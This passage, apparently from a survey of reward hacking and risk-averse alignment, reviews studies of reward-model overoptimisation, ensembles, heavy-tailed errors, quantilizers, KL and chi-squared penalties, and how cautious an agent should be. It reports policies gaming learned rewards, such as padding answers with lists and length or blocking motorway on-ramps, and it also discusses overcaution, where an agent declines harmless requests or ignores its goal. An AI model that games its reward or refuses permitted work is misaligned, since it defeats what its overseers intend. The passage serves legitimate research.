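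Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller *proxy* models on those labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked the language model's score under both the proxy and the gold model.

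They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) or d = exp(α/β − 1) respectively, and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The fall is called *overoptimisation*. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score. A KL penalty had much the same effect on it as stopping training early.

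Simple random error would not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy score, though by a smaller amount. The same shrinkage corrects the optimizer's curse. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the proxies' errors must break those assumptions or something other than noise is involved.

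Reward hacking can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons.

More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

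σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards across answers, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the bound stops rising once K reaches about 8.7. Doubling the data moves that point by only about 0.7. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

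The bound holds however the designer uses the comparisons, so it applies to every risk measure. Caution may stop the true reward from falling, but it cannot raise the average gain above what the data support. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, whereas real reward models can generalise between similar answers.

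### Ensembles of five

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five proxies. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In one version, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to roughly match how often human annotators disagree.

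In best-of-n sampling with correct labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all avoided overoptimisation and improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but using the mean eventually led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious rules (the minimum and the variance rule) still avoided it.

The cautious rules did less well in reinforcement learning, where they reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough. Training on a single proxy reward required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

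When the labels were correct, averaging was enough for best-of-n sampling, and an agent that maximises expected reward already averages. Caution improved on averaging when the labels were noisy or the optimisation was stronger.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They made the ensembles more diverse by pretraining five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their highest-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

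They then compared summaries chosen with the reward models' help against the starting model's own summaries, using a larger reward model as judge. Summaries chosen by averaging five models with different pretraining won 90% of the comparisons, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a similar result for ensembles that need less compute: those whose members had separately trained adapters (small sets of added weights) were less prone to reward hacking than those whose members differed only in a final layer.

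Eisenstein and colleagues found that the choice of rule mattered less than diversity among the reward models. The mean performed best or nearly best in most cases, and the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives. Cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller reward models on one summarisation task.

Neither study can show which risk measure is best, because each of them reduces to the minimum across five equally weighted models when the tail fraction is small enough. This holds for CVaR and EVaR at any tail fraction up to 0.2, and for VaR at any tail fraction below 0.2.

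### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways in which trained policies exploited the whole ensemble:

- **Lists:** about 8% of the assistant answers in the human data were lists. After training, about half of the policy's answers were.
- **Length:** summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- **Copying:** the same summaries copied about twice as much text from the original.
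- **Brevity:** summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- **Vagueness:** those summaries also left out more numbers.

All the ensemble members treated these changes as improvements, so combining their scores more cautiously could not discourage the changes. Translation invariance makes the problem worse. If every model overrates an answer by c, then VaR, every coherent measure and the entropic measure all raise the answer's score by exactly c. In the opening example, the variance rule would need a coefficient above 25, compared with the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used, to rank the plain answer above the one that every model overrates.

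No ensemble member represents the hypothesis that lists add nothing, so it has zero probability under the posterior, and neither CVaR nor the worst-case rule takes it into account.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A designer can instead measure how unfamiliar an answer is. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a single reward model. Its last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of numbers e that describe the answer. They estimate the uncertainty of that reward as

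b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

where M (a matrix here) summarises the descriptions of all the training answers and b sets the confidence level. The uncertainty is large for an answer unlike those in training, even if five separate models would agree about it.

AdvPO chooses the policy that does best under the worst set of last-layer reward weights in a confidence region. It applies that worst case to the policy as a whole, which is provably less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. It also subtracts the score of reference answers, much as BROIL's baseline version subtracts the demonstrator's return. Its weakness is that every set of weights uses the same representation of an answer. If the network represents a sound answer and a deceptive one in the same way, they get the same reward under every set of weights.

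### What the newer methods are cautious about

Many recent methods described as risk-averse or uncertainty-aware deal with different kinds of uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, make the KL penalty larger for answers on which reward models disagree. In their example, the policy starts by picking at random among three answers. Optimising noisy reward estimates left it worse than random in 39% of simulations, and accounting for the variance reduced this to 0.15%. Their theory assumes that errors are independent and average zero, so it does not cover shared errors.

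They then trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, eighty times with each method, using ten reward models. A separate reward model supplied the true score, which varied less between runs with the variance-aware method. This may be partly because the variance multiplies the KL penalty, so high variance keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

In other tests, language models simulated a diverse population and gave each text a range of scores, so the variance represented disagreement between people. Banerjee and colleagues defined the true reward as the midpoint of the range, so the estimates had no systematic error for the policy to exploit.

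*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards where three simulated annotators disagree or where an agent's several estimates of future reward disagree. Reward hacking fell by up to 93.6% in grid worlds. Singha assumes that the reward's error grows with these disagreements, which is the point in dispute. An agent that has exploited a faulty reward many times may predict that reward so accurately that its estimates agree.

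Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, come closer to addressing the question. They learn a distribution over rewards that is wider for behaviour people have rarely compared, then maximise CVaR. But their planning method combines this uncertainty with randomness in the environment. Such methods usually treat each reward as a new random draw, although the unknown reward function is fixed.

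Two papers from September 2026 apply CVaR only to chance. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single language model whose tail fraction users can adjust without retraining. The tail consists of the model's worst possible answers to a prompt, as scored by one fixed reward model, so the method, like RAD, doesn't account for errors in the reward model.

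*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that maximises CVaR over possible runs while an adversary flips some of the comparison labels it learns from. In the paper's bound on total regret, the term for flipped labels grows with 1/α, where α is the tail fraction, because CVaR can multiply the weight of a badly estimated run by that much. At α = 0.1, the term is ten times as large as it is for expected reward. The agent is also optimistic about the reward. It plans for the plausible reward function that allows the highest CVaR, so its caution applies to bad luck during a run and not to uncertainty about what people want.

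| Method | Risk measure ranges over | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Reward hypotheses | Mean, minimum, or mean minus variance |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Reward hypotheses | Mean, median, minimum, or mean minus standard deviation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward hypotheses | Worst case |
| PG-BROIL | Reward hypotheses | Mean and CVaR |
| Banerjee and colleagues, with an ensemble | Reward hypotheses | KL penalty scaled by variance |
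| Xu and colleagues | Reward hypotheses mixed with chance | CVaR |
| Banerjee and colleagues, with a simulated population | Annotator disagreement | KL penalty scaled by variance |
| Singha | Annotator disagreement and value estimates | Discounted reward |
| RAD | Sampled responses | Spectral measures |
| Liu and colleagues | Sampled responses | CVaR |
| Ni and Lai | Sampled runs | CVaR, with optimism about the reward |

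Only methods that measure risk across reward hypotheses directly address uncertainty about which reward is right. Disagreement among annotators is different, because they may all make the same mistake, and their differences in taste would remain even if the designer knew exactly what each wanted. Caution across reward hypotheses has worked against some hacks, such as idling in the TrashBot task, and Bayesian REX used VaR to expose the Beam Rider policy that does nothing. In both cases, the posterior included rewards under which the hack did badly.

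### Rare answers with enormous scores

Even without shared errors, a few extreme scores can lead to reward hacking. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases.

Suppose that under the starting policy, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and is unrelated to the true reward. A new policy gives answers with errors above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. These answers add at least 10 to its average proxy score but leave its average true reward unchanged. The first row of the table gives this policy's KL divergence. The other rows give the KL divergence of policies that inflate the scores of five reward models with independent errors just as much.

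| What the policy exploits | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| The minimum of five scores for each answer | 0.98 | 0.0019 |
| The lowest of five averages for the whole policy | 0.76 | 0.0014 |

As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so no KL penalty can prevent this. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise the average error by at most 0.55.

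Scoring each answer by the lowest reward that any of the reward models gives it increases the KL divergence needed for reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. No other coherent risk measure can do better, because none scores an answer below that minimum. Applying the worst-case rule to the whole policy instead of to each answer is easier to exploit here, since the policy can fool each model with a different answer.

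An ensemble may still help a lot in practice. At t = 1,000, the starting policy has a 10⁻⁹ probability of giving an answer that fools one model and a 10⁻⁴⁵ probability of giving one that fools all five. Training is very unlikely to find the second kind.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, and the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. But the errors could still be heavy-tailed even if the rewards are light-tailed, and future reward models may behave differently. A designer can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward.

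"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The paper questions whether errors are independent in practice, and reward models' shared preference for lists and long summaries supports that doubt.

### Limiting the optimisation instead

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how hard the agent optimises it. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction q of what a trusted reference policy would do, ranked by proxy reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact definition, including a rule for ties.

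A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in 100,000 decisions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000. CVaR uses the same kind of cap, but on the probabilities of reward hypotheses instead of actions. The quantilizer's cap limits the chance of disaster even if every reward model scores the disaster too highly.

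Quantilization offers less protection against hacks that are already common in the reference policy. If 8% of the reference policy's answers are lists, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 could use lists 80% of the time. The designer also needs a trustworthy reference policy, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where one would come from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a quantilizing agent whose threshold the designer must set, and leaves open whether the agent could learn to set it.

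Another option is to replace the KL penalty with one based on the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which grows much faster when a policy makes a rare action common. In the heavy-tailed example with one reward model, χ² is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence shrinks. In general, a policy can raise its average error by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the reference, so the penalty limits the error only if that standard deviation is finite.

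Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this penalty. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions that a base policy meets. If σ is the standard deviation of each reward under that policy, then

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

where the gains are relative to the base policy and χ² compares how often the two policies visit each situation and action. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least half a standard deviation. With χ² = 4, the bound is negative, so it promises no improvement.

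The experiments covered four penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed, and an agent without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the motorway could drive faster. The table shows the true reward at the best penalty strength in each case, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
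|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

For insulin dosing, nearly all the improvement comes from measuring visits instead of actions. Slightly smaller doses look harmless one at a time but eventually lead to dangerous glucose levels. For the chatbot, the two measurements are equivalent, and the advantage of χ² over KL is small. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a real designer would not have. A designer could use the formula to choose a strength, but would need an estimate of r.

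This remedy resembles a risk measure because its guarantee holds for every true reward with the assumed correlation, so maximising the bound protects against the worst of them without having to list them. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, likewise describe their χ² penalty as implicit pessimism. They prove that a method with this penalty needs data covering only one good policy, whereas a method without pessimism generally needs data covering every policy it might choose. They also note that collecting new comparisons during training reduces overoptimisation but is often too expensive.

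Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses scepticism about optimising less, because that restricts all of an agent's planning, whether or not the reward is wrong. It lists training with robust objectives as an alternative. A penalty based on disagreement between reward models, such as Banerjee and colleagues', can restrict the agent more selectively, but it will be too weak wherever the models share an error.

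## What caution costs and who should set its level

An agent that does nothing never hacks its reward, but it is useless. A designer who makes an agent more cautious therefore needs to measure both how much reward hacking the caution prevents and how much less useful it makes the agent.

### Measuring excess caution

The simplest measure of what caution gives up is the highest average return available under the posterior minus the average return of the cautious policy. In the crossing example, the detour gives up 5 per trip. The designer can calculate this before deployment, but the result is only as accurate as the posterior.

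Researchers know the true reward in a simulation, so they can measure regret instead. Regret includes losses from both caution and ignorance, so they also need a risk-neutral agent with the same posterior for comparison. The cautious robot, which takes the detour, does 50 worse than the risk-neutral one if crossing is really worth +50, and 500 better if it is really worth −500.

For an assistant that handles requests, designers can collect requests that people judge harmless and record how often the assistant declines, asks for permission or gives an answer too vague to use. A risk-neutral version of the assistant is again the right comparison, because an assistant may also decline tasks it cannot do.

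Caution also makes an agent favour the option with the most certain score. If standing still scores 0 under every hypothesis, the agent favours standing still. If the designer subtracts a demonstrator's return from every policy's return, the agent favours copying the demonstrator, which then scores 0 whatever the true reward is. The designer can measure this effect by the share of decisions in which the agent takes the safe option although another has a higher average return. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, describes an extreme form, *blindness to success*, in which a robot stays in places it is sure about and ignores its goal. With a large enough penalty for variance, such a robot might choose a harmful action because it is certain of that action's reward.

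### Reading a frontier of return and risk

Suppose the robot in the crossing example can also travel along the edge of the uncertain region, with returns of −50, −10, 0, 10 and 10 under the five hypotheses.

| Policy | Expected return | CVaR at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 0 |
| Skirt the edge | 4 | −30 |
| Cross on 80% of trips, otherwise detour | 4 | −216 |
| Cross | 5 | −270 |

A designer can plot expected return against CVaR for every policy. A policy is on the *frontier* if no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Crossing on 80% of trips is not on the frontier, because skirting has the same expected return and a much better CVaR.

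The slope of the frontier is the amount of CVaR given up for each extra unit of expected return. Moving from the detour to skirting the edge gives up 7.5 units of CVaR per unit of return, and moving from skirting to crossing gives up 240. Varying the weight λ on expected return, as Brown and colleagues do with BROIL, moves the agent along the frontier. Here the agent takes the detour for λ below 0.88, skirts the edge up to about 0.996, and crosses above that.

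Every policy on this frontier is the best one for some λ, so the objective gives no way to choose λ. Ranking the policies by expected return always picks crossing, and ranking them by CVaR always picks the detour. The jump in the trade-off rate at skirting, from 7.5 to 240, doesn't justify choosing skirting as a compromise, because it doesn't show that a rate of 7.5 was acceptable. Many frontiers are smooth curves, and where they seem to bend depends on how the designer scales the axes.

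### Ways of setting the level

A regulator or a company can fix a tail fraction by rule for a whole class of machines. It needs to know how often people will tolerate a bad outcome, and the posterior must be accurate that far into the tail. Nobody needs to know the true reward, and an outsider can check that the designer complied. However, a fixed tail fraction ignores how much average reward the agent gives up by being cautious. If the +50 hypothesis were worth +5,000, the detour would give up 1,985 on average instead of 5, and an agent maximising CVaR at 0.10 would still take it.

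Researchers can tune the level of caution on held-out tasks, as Javed and colleagues did for some of their experiments. This weighs the benefits of caution against the reward it gives up, but someone has to know the true reward on those tasks or judge the results. The tasks must also include the dangers that the caution is meant to prevent, or it will seem to have no benefit. If a danger appears in one task in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

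If a designer tunes the level of caution to maximise the average learned score, a thorough search will always end with no caution, because no cautious policy can beat the policy that maximises that average. In the earlier example of five reward models, a chatbot that maximises the average score gives the answer that one model overrates, while one that maximises the lowest score gives the plain answer. Choosing the plain answer lowers the average learned score by 0.3 but raises the true score by 1.5. Hahami and colleagues treat a widening gap between learned and gold scores as the standard sign of reward hacking, and a designer who tunes on the learned score cannot see that gap.

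Hahami and colleagues avoid tuning by tying the variance penalty to the KL penalty's coefficient, k. This requires a well-calibrated posterior. If the reward models show only half the true standard deviation, their variance is a quarter of the true value. A developer who tunes the variance penalty could compensate by making its coefficient four times as large, and Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuned coefficients have been compensating for such errors. To improve calibration, they suggest training reward models on graded preferences with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast. They also allow a multiplier on k to reflect how pessimistic the developer wants to be, but someone has to choose it.

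The last possibility is to adopt the user's own attitude to risk, which requires measuring it. Economists often do this with a list of gambles. In one version that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people choose ten times between a gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and one that pays $3.85 or $0.10, as the chance of the higher prize rises from 10% to 100%. A risk-neutral person picks the safer gamble four times and then switches. Between 56% and 81% of participants switched later, depending on the condition.

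Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that such lists are good enough to calibrate a machine. The results vary with the size of the prizes, the probabilities and the context, and hypothetical choices predict real ones poorly. People's general descriptions of their own attitude to risk are more reliable but too coarse to yield a precise tail fraction.

Even an accurate measurement of a person's aversion to chance would be the wrong basis for deciding how cautious an assistant should be when the reward is uncertain. Kate books the mediocre restaurant because it has a table and she dislikes leaving her dinner to chance. Knowing this is little help to an assistant that is unsure which restaurant she likes. Brown and colleagues similarly see no obvious way to adapt methods that copy a demonstrator's aversion to chance to handle uncertainty about the reward.

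### One choice or a hundred thousand

Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right level of caution depends on whom the machine acts for, a question Thoma calls the *moral proxy problem*. The machine may act for the individual who would otherwise have decided, such as a driver, or for someone who controls many machines, such as a designer or regulator.

In one example, an automated rescue centre has a single team and two accidents. The team can go to one accident and certainly save one person, or go to the other, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But the designer decides how the centre will act every time. Across 100 independent choices, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves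 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. If 100,000 cars in this situation stay in lane, about 300 people die, compared with about 200 if they all change lanes.

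This argument works only if the gamble is much better on average or is repeated many times. If the chance of saving three people is only 34%, the gamble still saves slightly more people on average, 1.02 instead of 1. But over a hundred choices, it has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than saving one for certain each time. That chance falls to 1% only after about 27,000 choices.

Thoma sees drawbacks to both approaches. Following the individual's attitude respects reasonable disagreement about risk and is fairer to users who have to answer for what their machines do, but the combined outcome is almost certainly worse. Following the designer's view avoids that loss, but it gives companies and governments control over decisions that people used to make for themselves. Appealing to shared responsibility doesn't avoid the choice, because the designer still has to frame the decision one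 way or the other before programming the machine.

Some researchers take the individual's view without arguing for it. MIT's Moral Machine website collected people's judgements about how a single self-driving car should handle an unavoidable crash. Thoma objects that the programmers of such cars are deciding how to handle hundreds or thousands of similar situations, and that people might judge the whole set differently.

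### When every copy makes the same mistake

The totals in Thoma's examples are predictable because the accidents are independent. Errors in a learned reward are not independent, because every machine that uses the reward shares them. Suppose the rescue centre is sure to reach the three people, but its learned reward has a 50% chance of wrongly counting people who were never in danger. If all the cases are alike, a hundred such choices save either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. The designer has a 50% chance of doing worse than the certain rescues, the same as with a single accident.

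If n copies act at once, the variance of their average return is

shared variance + (independent variance) / n

If a million robots cross, the standard deviation of their average return is about 118, because they all share one unknown reward. It would be about 0.12 if each robot's reward were drawn separately from the table.

Thoma's argument therefore supports risk neutrality about chance, which J(π, R) already averages out, but not about the uncertain reward. It doesn't follow that the designer must be cautious about the reward. Someone who values every life saved equally may still prefer an even chance of saving 300 people to saving 100 for certain, but they can't defend that choice by saying that the total will almost certainly be better.

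Clatterbuck and colleagues expect automation to make risk aversion less sensible, because people who refuse a single favourable bet may accept a hundred of them. They also note that automated systems are often correlated, and cite the flash crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading. Repetition gives less protection the more closely the systems' errors are correlated.

Having many copies of a robot can even be a reason for more caution. The entropic measure calls for more caution as the stakes grow. A designer who applies it with θ = 0.0005 to the sum of all the robots' returns would let one robot cross, but not ten.

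One advantage of shared errors is that all the copies can learn from one copy's result. Suppose a designer with a hundred robots sends one across first, observes the true value, and sends the rest only if crossing is worthwhile. The average total rises from 500 to 3,173, and the worst total improves from −50,000 to −500. But someone has to recognise a bad result, and the robot's own learned reward may give that result a high score.

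### Whose attitude a machine should follow

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, distinguish two kinds of AI agent. *Proxy agents* represent their users, as a personal assistant does, and should copy their attitudes to risk. *Off-the-shelf tools* exist to produce good results, so developers should set their attitudes or tightly limit them. Developers can choose from a range of arrangements, listed here from least to most developer control:

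- The agent copies the user's attitude.
- It copies the user's attitude unless that is unreasonable.
- It starts from a default and adjusts partly to the user.
- It adopts an attitude common in the user's demographic group.
- The user picks from a menu of agents with fixed attitudes.
- The developer fixes the attitude, but varies it with the stakes and the type of task.
- The developer fixes one attitude for everything.

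The case for copying the user's level of caution is strongest if people care about risk for its own sake. A financial adviser who secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins has still harmed the client if the client objects to having risks taken with their savings, but not if the client cares only about money.

However, some users are reckless, and an agent that copies their attitude to risk may harm other people. Developers share responsibility for what their agents do, so they have reason to set limits. Copying can also hurt the user, since someone who insists on the safest option for every investment will probably retire with much less money.

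When developers don't know a user's attitude to risk, Buchak would have them assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs everyone's permission to drive anyway, but doesn't need it to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that an overcautious agent also harms people by depriving them of possible gains. Assuming that losses matter more than missed gains is itself risk-averse.

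A menu avoids the need to measure anyone's attitude to risk, as long as users can see what each choice involves. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an investment firm's figures for 1970 to 2014, in which a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and an aggressive one 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. For AI travel assistants, they suggest publishing the percentage of missed flights and the average time spent in airports. Such figures show users the trade-off in terms they understand. But they cover only risks that have already appeared, and an error in the reward may stay hidden until the agent meets a new situation.

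Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) instead proposes training AIs to value extra money and computing power less the more they have, so that even a misaligned AI would prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky rebellion.

### Asking questions instead of accepting more risk

Moving along a frontier trades return against risk, but better information can improve both. Suppose the robot can ask a reliable person whether crossing is harmful, and crosses only if the answer is no. Its average return rises from 5 to 32, and its CVaR at 0.10 is 0, the same as for the detour. An agent that maximises only CVaR would still give up no return for the answer, because any sacrifice lowers its return in the worst cases. An agent that gives expected return a weight of λ and would otherwise take the detour would give up as much as 32λ.

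In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed a way to choose such questions. In their example, Alice writes a reward for an assistant that books flights. In training, the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, so Alice doesn't notice that the reward lacks a penalty for overnight flights. With ordinary inverse reward design, the assistant learns only that the $7 flight is best. In the active version, Alice chooses between two incomplete rewards, one of which leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth the extra $2.

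Comparing options that are not the best can reveal much more than naming the best one. With ten candidate rewards, there are only ten possible answers to which is best, but about 3.6 million full rankings. The method picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the agent's uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true reward. The subtraction steers the method away from questions that Alice would answer almost at random.

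Mindermann and colleagues simulated flight booking and a navigation task, asking 20 questions per experiment and testing in 100 new environments. Small questions chosen at random gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Choosing the most informative questions improved results further and often identified the true reward exactly. The agent always planned for the posterior mean, so the improvement came from information, not from caution. But questions about the training environment can't reveal the value of something absent from it, such as lava.

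Liampas deals with this by asking a person about batches of environments the agent meets in use, and by having the agent plan cautiously in the meantime. On 12 by 12 grids, the method identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. The earlier method, which used a single training environment, came close after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. Liampas also reports that one to six questions were enough, but the person must answer each question separately for every environment in the batch, so the number of answers is the fairer comparison.

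While the posterior was wide, the cautious planner took very safe routes and earned much less than a risk-neutral planner would have. Early on, its return had roughly half the variance of the risk-neutral planner's. The earnings gap closed abruptly at about the time the risk-neutral planner's performance became optimal. When Liampas kept introducing new features, the agent needed about 40 answers.

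Both studies simulated the person's answers with a program that knew the true reward, so real people would probably need to answer more questions. The larger danger is that the posterior narrows around the wrong reward. Mindermann and colleagues found that when their method wrongly assumed a linear reward, its uncertainty fell but it still performed badly in new environments, and no risk measure can correct that error.
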